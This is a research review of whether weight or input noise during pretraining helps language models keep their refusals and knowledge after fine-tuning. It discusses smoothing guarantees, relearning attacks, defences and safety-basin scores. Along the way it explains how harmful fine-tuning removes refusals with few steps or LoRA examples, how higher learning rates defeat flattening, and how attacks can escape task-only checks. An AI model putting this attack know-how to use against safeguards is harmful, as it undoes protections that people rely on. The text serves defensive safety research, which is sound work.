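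The models pretrained without dropout had a lower loss, and the Pythia ones also did better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. After fine-tuning, the BERT model pretrained without dropout did better on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, and was slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. All the BERT models used dropout during fine-tuning, so the difference came from pretraining.

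Using dropout for only the first 35% of pretraining also made the models worse than using none. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3, which makes it more likely that dropout itself was the cause.

These tests measure how well a model learns a new task, not how much it forgets. They show that dropout makes models learn the new task less well, so it would have to reduce forgetting enough to make up for that. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, dropout increased forgetting.

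### Is a model that is easy to edit also easy to damage?

Liu, Bauer and Manning also tried to change facts stored in their BERT models. They shuffled the answers within each category of fact, so that a country might get another country's capital, and tried to make the model give the new answer. One method, MEND, trains a small network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a weight change that alters one fact and leaves others alone. With enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often in the model without dropout. Another method, ReFT, adjusts activations instead of weights, and worked equally well with and without dropout.

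Their explanation is that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. They tested each edit on phrasings the editor had not seen. If "The capital of France is" and "France is governed from" draw on separate copies, an edit based on one phrasing may leave the other answer unchanged. This is plausible, but they did not look for the copies directly.

Easy editing helps a developer who wants to correct an outdated fact, but it could hurt retention. Fine-tuning also changes weights by following gradients, so facts that are easy to overwrite on purpose might also be easy to overwrite by accident. If that were the main effect, though, dropout should reduce forgetting, but the only direct comparison found more forgetting with dropout.

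Protecting a model from deliberate changes may be a different problem from protecting it from accidental ones. If a fact is stored in one place, an editor may find it easily, but unrelated training may also be less likely to disturb it than if it were stored in many places. Removing a model's refusals is more like editing, since the change is deliberate. But these edits targeted facts from pretraining, and models learn to refuse later, so I wouldn't infer anything about refusals from them.

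### Noise on the input

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng et al., 2020) perturbs a model's input embeddings during pretraining. Its method, ALUM, starts with tiny Gaussian noise, then takes one step in the direction that changes the model's predictions most. The training loss penalizes this change. The random start is necessary because the gradient of the penalty is zero at the unperturbed embeddings. The final perturbation is closer to SAM's than to ordinary Gaussian noise, but it acts on the input instead of the weights.

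They pretrained a BERT model for a million steps, using ALUM for the second half. For comparison, they trained an ordinary BERT model for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long. They then fine-tuned both models on each task.

| Test after fine-tuning | Ordinary pretraining | ALUM |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| HellaSwag | 40.3 | 44.0 |
| ANLI | 47.8 | 50.1 |

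Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to each passage, and ANLI consists of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. ALUM raised the score by 1.2 points on ordinary SQuAD and by 4.2 on the adversarial version, so besides improving the model in general, it added some robustness to misleading text that survived fine-tuning.

A fairly short phase of ALUM training was enough to improve RoBERTa, which had already had much more pretraining than BERT. Liu, Cheng and colleagues trained RoBERTa for another 100,000 steps. Ordinary training brought no improvement on the two tasks they checked, but ALUM raised the larger RoBERTa model's ANLI score from 49.7 to 57.0. Watts and colleagues later found that SAM, similarly, gave much of its benefit when they used it only at the end of pretraining. Liu, Cheng and colleagues did not test for forgetting, which would have meant measuring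 whether the fine-tuned models could still fill in missing words as well as before.

*DP-Forward* (2023) comes closer to plain Gaussian noise. To protect privacy, it adds noise to the embeddings, which hides the exact text a user submits. The experimenters continued BERT's pretraining on about 600 million words of Wikipedia with noisy embeddings, then used the same kind of noise in fine-tuning and in the final test. At four noise levels, the extra pretraining raised accuracy at judging film reviews by 0.5 to 1.6 points, but the test has only 872 sentences, so each score has a margin of error of about three points. At best, the result shows that pretraining with noise helps a model handle the same kind of noise later.

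Corrupted training text is a separate matter, even when it is called "Gaussian noise". In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, the term refers to junk text made of tokens whose ID numbers follow a normal distribution.

### What vision models kept after fine-tuning on clean images

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues asked whether robustness from noisy pretraining survives fine-tuning without noise (*Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, 2023). They pretrained an image classifier on ImageNet with Gaussian noise added to the pixels, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

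They measured robustness by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Suppose the most common class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂. Then no change to the image of length less than

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.84 and p₂ = 0.16, the two values are about 1 and −1, so R is about 0.25. Certified accuracy at 0.25 is the share of images that the classifier gets right with R at least that large.

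| Noise in pretraining | Part trained in fine-tuning | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole network | 97.8% | 10.1% |
| One level, σ = 0.25 | Whole network | 94.4% | 21.6% |
| One level, σ = 0.25 | Last layer only | 84.8% | 65.9% |
| Several levels and clean images | Whole network | 98.0% | 71.4% |
| Several levels and clean images | Last layer only | 96.0% | 67.3% |

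The network pretrained with one noise level was robust when only its last layer was trained, but fine-tuning the whole network on clean images destroyed most of that robustness. The robustness survived when pretraining used a mixture of noise levels and clean images. Certified accuracy then rose from 65.9% after one pass through the fine-tuning data to 71.4% after the full run.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between the pretraining and fine-tuning data. A network pretrained only on noisy images has to change a lot during fine-tuning on clean images, and it loses its robustness in the process, whereas one pretrained on clean images needs only small adjustments.

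The network never sees an almost clean image, even though the noise has a mean of zero, because in high dimensions the noise almost never comes close to zero. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and at σ = 0.25 the total length of the noise is nearly always between 13.3 and 14.4.

The GO optimizer has the same property. With 127 million weights and σ = 0.01, it computes every gradient at a distance of almost exactly 113 from the clean weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning computes gradients at the clean weights themselves. Mixing several noise levels, including zero, might therefore preserve more of GO's benefit.

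I expect a smaller gain than in the vision experiment. Pretraining at one noise level lowered the image classifier's clean accuracy by almost ten points when only the last layer was fine-tuned, which suggests that the pretrained layers were poorly adapted to clean images. GO's loss at the clean weights was only 0.03 higher than AdamW's, so its model needed much less adjustment.

The vision result also depended on the type of normalization. Batch normalization rescales activations using averages over many images. Those averages changed when the noisy images disappeared, which made it harder to keep both robustness and clean accuracy. Qiu and colleagues replaced batch normalization with layer normalization, which treats each image separately. Language models generally normalize each token separately, so they should not have this problem.

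### Noisy gradients and private pretraining

*VaultGemma*, which Google pretrained with noisy gradients to protect privacy, is the largest published example of private pretraining with open weights. At each of 100,000 steps, Google limited each passage's gradient to a maximum length C, summed about 518,000 of these gradients, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.61·C to the total for each weight. After division by the number of passages, the noise across a billion weights has a length of about 0.04·C. That is substantial because gradients from different passages partly cancel, so their average is usually much shorter than C.

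Gradient noise could also favour flat minima. The noise from one step stays in the weights, so the next gradient is computed at a slightly disturbed point. In Zhou and colleagues' theory, stronger disturbances make training more likely to end in a flatter minimum. But private pretraining clips the gradients as well as adding noise, and clipping limits what the model can learn from unusual passages, so comparing a private model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of the noise.

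The loss of knowledge is large. *VaultGemma* answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B. In the same evaluation, Google's researchers prompted the model with about a million excerpts from its training data and detected no memorization.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which was released before the Wikipedia articles existed.

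They also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, in 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the pretrained model learned even facts that appeared once per pass. With a noise multiplier of 0.7 or more, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. VaultGemma's multiplier was 0.61, but its batches were enormous, so these thresholds don't apply to it directly. The experiment does show that retention tests can mislead, because a model that never learned rare facts cannot forget them and may look robust for that reason.

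Little is known about how VaultGemma behaves after fine-tuning. Google's *VaultGemma model card* describes it as a pretrained model that users can tune to follow instructions, but the technical report gives no results from such tuning.

The closest evidence comes from an older study. In *Training Text-to-Text Transformers with Privacy Guarantees*, Ponomareva, Bastings and Vassilvitskii (2022) pretrained small T5 models with noisy gradients, then fine-tuned them without noise on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The models still reached high accuracy. However, fine-tuning lasted 150,000 steps of 128 examples, about 19 million examples in total, so the models had ample opportunity to make up for a weaker start. The result shows that a model can still learn after private pretraining, but it is little evidence of how much the model would retain.

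Ramesh and colleagues did measure retention, but they injected the noise during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, with and without noisy gradients, and tested it on 250 Wikipedia articles from its pretraining data. Accuracy on these articles did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

### Noise that prepares a model for rounding

Much recent work on noise injection aims at quantization. *WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took pretrained Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion weights and trained them further for use at low precision. This kind of training keeps precise weights but computes the loss with rounded ones. WinQ adds Gaussian noise to the precise weights before rounding them, and occasionally moves them partway towards their rounded values. Below 4 bits, it trained models up to four times as fast as earlier methods, or improved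 their performance by up to 8.8% with the same amount of compute.

Here the noise is meant to get the weights out of nearly level regions, which is almost the opposite of its purpose in GO. Li and colleagues found that low-precision training stalls around saddle points, where the loss is nearly level but curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. In 3-bit training, the share of curvatures close to zero rose from 7% to 41%. The noise tended to make the negative curvatures larger. A benefit from weight noise therefore doesn't prove that the model has found a flatter minimum.

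In *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models*, Pandey, Chavan and colleagues (2026) added noise to the attention logits while fine-tuning two models with about three billion weights on Alpaca. These logits are the scores that determine how much each token draws on the others. The mathematical argument again uses the trace of the Hessian, but with respect to the logits instead of the weights.

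After quantization, average accuracy was higher with noise in 20 of 24 comparisons, usually by less than one point. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gains were 0.6 to 0.9 points with 8-bit weights and activations, where rounding does little harm, and −0.1 to 0.7 points when both were 4-bit, where rounding greatly reduces accuracy. If the noise had mainly made the model tolerate rounding, we would expect larger gains at 4 bits. The noise may just have made fine-tuning work slightly better.

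Even a large gain in this setting would be weak evidence about fine-tuning, because the number format limits how far rounding can move a weight. If a layer's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and the developer stores them in 4 bits, there are 16 possible values, 0.0133 apart. Rounding then moves no weight by more than 0.0067, and the typical error is about 0.004. The developer can calculate this error during training and choose the noise to match, as Xia and colleagues do at the start of each epoch.

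Fine-tuning has no such limit. The optimizer computes a new direction from the model's gradient at every step, and whoever runs it can continue until the model has learned the new task. If pretraining has flattened the loss in one direction, fine-tuning may go farther in that direction or take another. One method can help with both fine-tuning and rounding, since SAM reduced forgetting and quantization damage in Watts and colleagues' experiments. But a noise-trained model's performance after rounding does not show how well it will withstand fine-tuning, so a developer would have to fine-tune it to find out.

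## Should pretraining noise be expected to protect safety training from harmful fine-tuning?

There is little reason to expect pretraining noise to give safety training much protection from harmful fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee that holds for every weight change of a given length, including one chosen by an attacker. But in the model they measured, the guarantee covers only about one eighteenth of the distance that the weights moved in ten steps of harmful fine-tuning. Developers also teach refusals after pretraining, when noise is no longer being injected. Nobody appears to have published a test of a noise-pretrained model under harmful fine-tuning, so the arguments for and against protection rest on theory and on experiments with related methods.

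### A guarantee that covers every direction

The quadratic formula for forgetting depends on the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights, which nobody knows in advance. The strongest version of Chen and colleagues' argument needs neither the quadratic approximation nor a guess about the attacker's data. Suppose a model keeps refusing harmful requests when we add random noise to its weights. Randomized smoothing then gives a lower bound on the model's average refusal rate after a weight change in any direction. The more noise the model tolerates, the larger the weight changes the bound covers. If pretraining with noise raises this tolerance, an attacker should have to move the weights farther to remove the refusals.

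Let S(θ) be a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model with weights θ refuses. The smoothed score p is the average of S(θ + ε) over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. After a weight change Δ, the smoothed score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. To find the floor, we convert the old score to standard deviations with Φ⁻¹, subtract the distance moved in units of σ, and convert back with Φ. A score of 0.9 corresponds to 1.28 standard deviations. A move of length σ reduces this to 0.28, which gives a floor of 0.61. A move of 2σ gives a floor of 0.24.

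The proof compares two clouds of noisy models with the same shape, one centred on the old weights θ and the other on the new weights θ + Δ. For a fixed average score p over the first cloud, the average over the second is lowest when all the successes lie on the side away from Δ, where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. In this worst case, the score is 1 on that side of a flat boundary perpendicular to Δ and 0 on the other.

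For the first cloud to average p, this boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations ahead of θ. Moving the centre a distance ‖Δ‖ towards the boundary reduces that gap to Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ standard deviations, which gives the formula. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other arrangement gives a lower score. Only the length of Δ matters, because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions. The formula gives the exact worst-case score, so any stronger guarantee requires more information about the model.

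### The guarantee ends long before the attack does

Chen and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. The most plausible basin size for this model is σ = 0.003. With p = 0.9, the floor falls to 0.5 at a distance of 1.28σ, or 0.0038.

| Weight change | Distance | Multiple of 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| Change at which the floor reaches 0.5 | 0.0038 | 1 |
| Ten steps of fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | 18 |
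| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 3.14 | about 820 |
| Random noise with σ = 0.003 | about 251 | about 65,000 |

At the AdvBench distance, the floor is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Keeping it at 0.5 with p still at 0.9 would require σ of about 0.055, which is about 18 times larger. This is far more noise than the model can tolerate, since its coding score reaches zero at σ = 0.006.

Raising p closer to 1 barely increases the covered distance. If a developer tested a million noisy copies, each on one harmful request, and every copy refused, that would support a smoothed score of about 0.999997. This score corresponds to 4.5 standard deviations and extends the covered distance only to 0.0136.

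The guarantee covers such a short distance because noise with σ = 0.003 typically moves the weights only 0.003 along any one direction. The harmful fine-tuning run moved them 0.071 in a single direction, about 24 times as far as the noise typically does.

A missing guarantee doesn't prove that refusals will fail, since a real model may do much better than the worst case. In the experiment, however, the ten AdvBench steps destroyed Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, while random noise that moves the weights more than 3,500 times as far leaves the model largely intact. Harmful fine-tuning therefore broke safety well inside the basin measured with random noise.

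Chen and colleagues' list of distances also includes 359 and 1,821, both longer than 251. So fine-tuning sometimes moves a model farther than random noise safely can. But the long distances don't prove that those models lost their abilities, because a model can move far in directions that hardly affect its output.

### The guarantee covers an average, not the deployed model

The floor applies to the smoothed score, which is an average over many noisy copies of a model, but users normally talk to one model with clean weights. In principle, that model could comply with every harmful request while its noisy copies refused, because a single setting of the weights has no effect on the average. This is an extreme case, but the guarantee doesn't exclude it, and an attacker only needs the clean model to comply.

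A company that sells fine-tuning could get around this by adding fresh noise to each copy of a customer's model it serves. The floor would then apply to the average over those copies. But noise with σ = 0.003 already reduces Qwen2.5-7B's coding ability, and the floor would still cover only a tiny distance. Anyone who downloads public weights can also leave the noise out.

Chen and colleagues extend the guarantee to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. This works because a change in a layer's input can have the same effect as a change in its weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, changing the input to x + δ gives the same output as adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W. That weight change has length ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖.

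If W roughly preserves lengths and the attacker shifts the input by a tenth of its length, the equivalent weight change is 0.1, or 26 times the distance the guarantee covers. Jailbreaks usually replace or add whole sentences, so most of them probably correspond to even larger weight changes.

### Refusals come after the noise

The smoothed refusal score describes the finished chat model, but pretraining noise acts on a model that has not yet learned to refuse. The GO optimizer lowers the curvature of the loss on web text. Safety training then changes the weights, usually without noise, and does not reward refusals that persist when the weights are perturbed.

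Safety training may also make only shallow changes to a model. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that these changes mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, rely on a small share of the model's neurons, and can depend on a single direction in its activations. It also cites a theory that further fine-tuning makes an aligned model revert towards what it learned in pretraining.

If that theory is right, it is unclear whether pretraining noise would help. Noise might make the pretrained behaviour more durable and so easier to return to, which would weaken safety training because a base model has little tendency to refuse. But a flatter pretraining loss also has a gentler slope back towards that behaviour, which might make the model less likely to revert.

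Flatness from pretraining could still give refusals some protection, even though the noise was injected before safety training. The curvature of any loss depends partly on how much the model's outputs change when its weights change. If noise makes the outputs on web text change less, the outputs on harmful requests, including refusals, may change less too, since these requests are mostly ordinary sentences.

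There is little evidence that pretraining noise protects safety training from harmful fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues found that SAM in pretraining lowered the curvature that ordinary fine-tuning encountered, but they measured the curvature of the pretraining loss at the pretrained weights and did not measure it again after safety training. They also leave open how flatness affects reinforcement learning and preference optimization, two common methods of safety training.

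Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that pretraining choices can matter two stages later, in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on texts about music until the models stopped improving. They then fine-tuned the models on chemistry and measured how much the models had forgotten about music. For some models, they had mixed part of the music data into the pretraining text.

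Right after the music stage, early exposure made almost no difference to the loss on music. After the chemistry stage, the models with more early exposure had clearly lower loss on music. The benefit remained when all the models saw the same total amount of music text and only the timing differed. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they taught instruction-following instead of music, and in models with a billion weights.

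These results support the objection as much as the reply. A model more easily loses skills it first learns after pretraining, and refusal is usually one of them. Putting the relevant data into pretraining helped, but weight noise adds no data about refusals. None of the experiments used safety data.

Feng and colleagues explain the benefit of early exposure with a two-layer linear network. Without early exposure, the network never develops features specific to the new skill, so later training has to alter features that other tasks share. Fine-tuning on another task then overwrites those shared features. With early exposure, the network stores part of the skill in features that the next task doesn't activate. That part survives because the gradient along those features is zero.

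This protection depends on fine-tuning data that doesn't activate the refusal feature. Chemistry texts may meet that condition, but harmful requests activate the feature, so an attacker who trains on them gets a gradient that directly changes it. Early exposure might therefore help refusals survive benign fine-tuning without making them much harder to remove on purpose.

A developer could still make noise relevant to safety by teaching safe behaviour during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to the pretraining mix improved models' alignment, complemented later training and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. With such data in the mix, the loss that noise smooths would include examples of good behaviour. It is an open question whether noise and this data together would protect against harmful fine-tuning better than the data alone.

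*Foundational Models Must Be Designed To Yield Safer Loss Landscapes*, a position paper, goes further and argues that developers must build resistance to harmful fine-tuning into pretraining. It proposes combining loss landscape shaping, constrained optimization, and techniques that make a model destroy itself under harmful training. This is much more targeted than flattening the loss on all text, and it offers little direct support for adding plain noise to the weights.

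### A flatter model may learn harmful behaviour just as fast

A defence that works by resistance has to slow harmful training. The GO model learned Alpaca at nearly the same rate as the ordinary one. This helps honest developers, but it suggests that an attacker could teach the model harmful skills about as quickly.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that flattening the loss alone is unlikely to resist harmful training, because flatter losses allow larger learning rates. For example, if an attacker uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 on a harmful loss with a curvature of 10, 35% of the distance to the minimum remains after ten steps. If a defender lowers the curvature to 1, 90% remains after ten steps, but the attacker can then safely raise the learning rate to 0.1, which reduces the distance remaining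 after ten steps to 35% again.

Flattening can even speed up an attack by allowing a higher learning rate, which has to stay below 2 divided by the highest curvature in any direction. Suppose the harmful direction has a curvature of 1 and an unrelated direction has a curvature of 100. The learning rate then has to stay below 0.02, and getting halfway to the harmful minimum takes about 34 steps. If pretraining noise lowers the unrelated curvature to 25, the limit rises to 0.08 and the attacker needs about 8 steps. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

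Rosati and colleagues allow that more selective flattening might provide some resistance. One candidate is *Antibody* (2026), a defence that flattens the loss on harmful examples during safety training. A flat loss produces small gradients, so harmful examples in a user's dataset should have less influence on the fine-tuned model.

Which of the two arguments applies depends largely on who sets the learning rate. A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can keep the rate low, and small gradients on harmful examples then slow the attack. But someone who has downloaded the weights can raise the rate until the attack works. Even in the company's case, pretraining noise is a weaker version of the same defence, because it doesn't single out harmful examples.

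However, learning speed on Alpaca is only a rough guide to how fast refusals disappear. Removing a model's refusals mostly exposes skills it already has, whereas teaching it a dangerous skill it lacks requires new learning. The chat models that Cao and colleagues studied could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after they had begun to comply with the harmful ones. A model could therefore learn new material at the normal speed and still keep refusing for longer.

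Better retention of general abilities may also make an attack harder to notice. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that a model can lose its safety while remaining good at the user's task, so a provider who checks only task performance won't see the damage. A noise-pretrained model that kept more of its general abilities would show even fewer signs of damage. To catch the attack, the provider would have to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

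### Harmful updates follow steep directions

Random noise prepares a model poorly for harmful fine-tuning if safety depends on a few directions in weight space along which the loss rises steeply. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in detail. It describes curvature with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sharply the model's output probabilities change in each direction of weight space. For a safety behaviour that the model has learned perfectly, F is also the Hessian of the loss.

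They first calculate that if fine-tuning moved a model with n weights a short distance r in a random direction, the expected loss of safety would be about r²/(2n) times the trace of F. The trace divided by n is the average curvature, which is tiny in a large model, so little safety would be lost. If safety depends on 100 directions in a model with a billion weights, for example, only about a ten-millionth of a random step's squared length would lie in those directions. A step of length 1 would move the weights about 0.0003 within them.

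Fine-tuning steps are not random. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. They distinguish two ways fine-tuning can reach the sensitive directions.

If the fine-tuning gradient initially points into the weight directions to which safety is most sensitive, movement along them grows in proportion to training time t, and the damage grows as t². If the gradient initially avoids these directions, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still turn later updates towards them. The movement then grows as t² and the damage as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Because this damage starts slowly and then accelerates, it might explain why fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes seems to break safety suddenly.

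Fine-tuning on data chosen to remove refusals probably belongs to the first case, where the damage begins at once. The theorem about bending paths matters more for honest users. It applies only early in training, and only if the curvature steers the path towards the sensitive directions. Checking this second condition in real models required too much computation, so the paper's claim that damage is inevitable rests on an untested assumption.

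Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers and found that a small number of directions accounted for most of the curvature. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and measured how much each weight change overlapped with these sensitive directions. When they updated all the weights, training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice produced about as much overlap as training on openly harmful data, and ordinary tasks produced much less. One selection of Alpaca examples was an exception, since it damaged safety without producing unusually high overlap. With LoRA, which many attackers use because it takes little compute, the overlap did not clearly track the damage.

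The distances for Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough estimate of how sharply the refusal loss curves along a harmful direction. Suppose the ten AdvBench steps raised the loss on refusals by 2, enough to cut the probability of a refusal's opening token from 90% to about 12%. In the quadratic approximation, ½·λ·0.071² = 2, which gives a curvature λ of about 800. Random noise with σ = 0.003 would add only ½·800·0.003², or 0.0036, to the loss along the same direction. On this estimate, refusals survive random noise because it moves the model very little along this direction, even though the loss curves sharply there.

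Even if larger models have wider basins, the guaranteed distance would probably still be too short. If a larger model kept the same smoothed score under twice as much noise, the guaranteed distance would double, but it would still be only about a ninth of the AdvBench distance. Fine-tuning also tends to move larger models farther.

Larger models are also vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes LoRA attacks that used only ten harmful examples. After the attacks, harmful requests to Gemma-2-2B succeeded more than 70% of the time on each of three safety tests. Qwen-14B, which has about seven times as many weights, failed similarly, so the extra tolerance that comes with size was not enough to protect it. Both models had ordinary pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show what noise would add.

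### Adding noise again during safety training

The most direct way to address these objections is to add noise while the model learns to refuse. Applying GO to the safety examples would train the model to keep refusing under noise, which would directly raise the smoothed refusal score.

At the estimated curvature of 800, noise with σ = 0.003 is probably too weak to flatten the harmful direction, because that direction adds only 0.0036 to the noisy refusal loss. At σ = 0.01 it adds 0.04, which would push training to flatten it much more strongly, but Qwen2.5-7B loses its coding ability well before that noise level. A model pretrained with noise might tolerate σ = 0.01. Pretraining noise would then support safety training by protecting the model's other skills while a noisier safety stage trained its refusals.

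The gain in resistance might still be small. In the quadratic approximation, the distance an attacker has to move the weights grows with the square root of the reduction in curvature. A hundredfold reduction would make the attacker go ten times as far, which might mean 100 training steps instead of 10, or the same 10 steps at a higher learning rate. That margin could be worthwhile against accidental damage, but it would barely hinder a deliberate attacker.

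Some evidence suggests that disturbing the weights after pretraining makes later-learned behaviour last longer. Feng and colleagues found that dropout during the second stage of training helped the skill learned in that stage survive the third, on top of the benefit from early exposure. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model pretrained with continuous dropout forgot the most. The two studies used different models and forms of dropout, but their contrasting results make it plausible that noise best protects what the model is learning while the noise is applied. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on unrelated data, so their result concerns accidental forgetting.

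*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies something closer to a deliberate attack. Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, and a relearning attack fine-tunes the model to bring it back. After unlearning with a standard method, one pass of fine-tuning on as few as 20 examples restored the knowledge in Zephyr-7B, an open chat model.

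Their defence solves

minimise over θ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of [forget loss at θ + δ] + λ·[retain loss at θ].

The forget loss is low when the model no longer has the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss is low when it keeps its other abilities. λ sets the balance between them. Only the forget loss is computed with the disturbed weights, so training focuses on making the removal durable. SAM finds the disturbance δ by moving the weights in the direction that undoes the unlearning fastest, which imitates the attack on a small scale.

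Fan and colleagues also tried other ways of smoothing the forget loss, including averaging it over Gaussian noise, and report that smoothing consistently improved resistance to relearning. This is the best evidence that noise can help a safety measure withstand hostile training, but they applied the noise to the safety objective itself, after pretraining. Gaussian noise also lacks SAM's main advantage, because its changes to the weights don't depend on what an attacker would do.

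## What do tests of related methods show about resisting harmful fine-tuning?

Related methods can slow harmful fine-tuning, but mostly when developers design them to target harmful data, and the protection usually fades as the attack gets longer or uses a higher learning rate. Random noise has the weakest results. In one 2026 test, refining a model's safety training with random weight changes did not even make its refusals hold up better under random weight noise. The most durable defence also acts during pretraining, but it keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model rather than adding noise.

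### Four conditions for a defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) lists four conditions for a defence. Three also appear in Rosati and colleagues' work: the model resists harmful training, keeps its performance on harmless tasks, and can still be trained by honest users. Strong resistance means that no amount of harmful training makes the model harmful. A weaker defence only has to ensure that making the model harmful takes more training than the attacker's budget allows.

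The fourth condition, generalization, requires the defence to work against harmful data that the developer did not use to build it. For example, a defence built with toxic text should also withstand training on answers to harmful questions. Trainability is optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is also safe from harmful fine-tuning.

The GO optimizer does fairly well on stability and trainability, the two conditions Chen and colleagues tested, but nobody has tested its resistance or generalization. If pretraining noise does produce resistance, that resistance could generalize well, because the method uses no harmful examples and so cannot become too specialised to them.

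Harmful fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals or teach it a harmful skill it lacks. A defence can work well against teaching the skill and still do nothing to stop the removal of refusals.

### Safety basins and the VISAGE score

Before Chen and colleagues' work on basins, *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reported that refusals in several open chat models persisted under random noise up to a sharp threshold. It called the level region within that threshold a safety basin and proposed a score, VISAGE, to compare the basins of different models.

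To compute VISAGE, the developer moves the model's weights by various amounts along random directions. At each point, the developer measures the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers. The safety margin is 100 minus this rate, and VISAGE is the average margin. If five sampled points have success rates of 0, 0, 10, 30 and 80, their margins are 100, 100, 90, 70 and 20, and the score is 76.

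The VISAGE score is meant to show differences that an ordinary safety test misses. Of 520 harmful requests, the safest of four models answered one (0.19%) and the least safe answered 13 (2.5%), so all four look safe at their released weights. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* argues that VISAGE measures how safe the models are at nearby weights, and therefore how risky it is to fine-tune them.

Four models are too few to show that the score predicts this risk. Even if the score ranked all four in order of vulnerability, a random ranking would do the same one time in 24. The models also came from different developers with different safety training, which could affect both basin width and the durability of refusals without one causing the other.

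A more basic problem with VISAGE is that harmful fine-tuning can remove refusals while the model is still well inside the basin, as it did in Qwen2.5-7B. VISAGE might still rank models correctly if those with wide basins also tend to be less steep in harmful directions. But a developer can't use it to predict how much harmful fine-tuning a model will withstand, and a high VISAGE score after pretraining with noise would be weak evidence of resistance.

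### Random perturbation during safety training

Random noise has a better chance of protecting refusals if developers apply it while the model is learning to refuse. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tried a version of this using zeroth-order optimization, which trains a model without computing gradients in the usual way. At each step, the program draws a random direction v, moves the weights a small distance β forwards and backwards along it, and compares the two losses. The estimated gradient is

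[L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v.

Suppose β is 0.001 and the two losses are 2.03 and 2.01. The slope along v is then 0.02/0.002 = 10, so the program moves the weights against v by 10 times the learning rate. Averaged over many random directions, this estimate equals the gradient of the smoothed loss, the same kind of objective that GO minimises. But GO computes a full gradient at each disturbed point, while the zeroth-order method measures only the slope along one line.

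That makes the zeroth-order method very imprecise for a large model. With d weights, a single estimate is typically about √d times as long as the true gradient (about 89,000 times for 8 billion weights), and nearly all of the extra length is in useless directions. Controlling this error requires a small learning rate, which makes training slow. Liu, Wu and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on safety data with ordinary gradients for 100 steps and added only ten zeroth-order steps at the end.

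They then disturbed the model and measured how often it answered harmful requests. The table gives two of their measures. The first uses a classifier to judge whether each answer is harmful, and the second counts every answer that does not open with a standard refusal phrase.

| Disturbance | Judged harmful, before refinement | Judged harmful, after | No refusal phrase, before | No refusal phrase, after |
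|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0% | 6.7% | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 14.7% | 14.0% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
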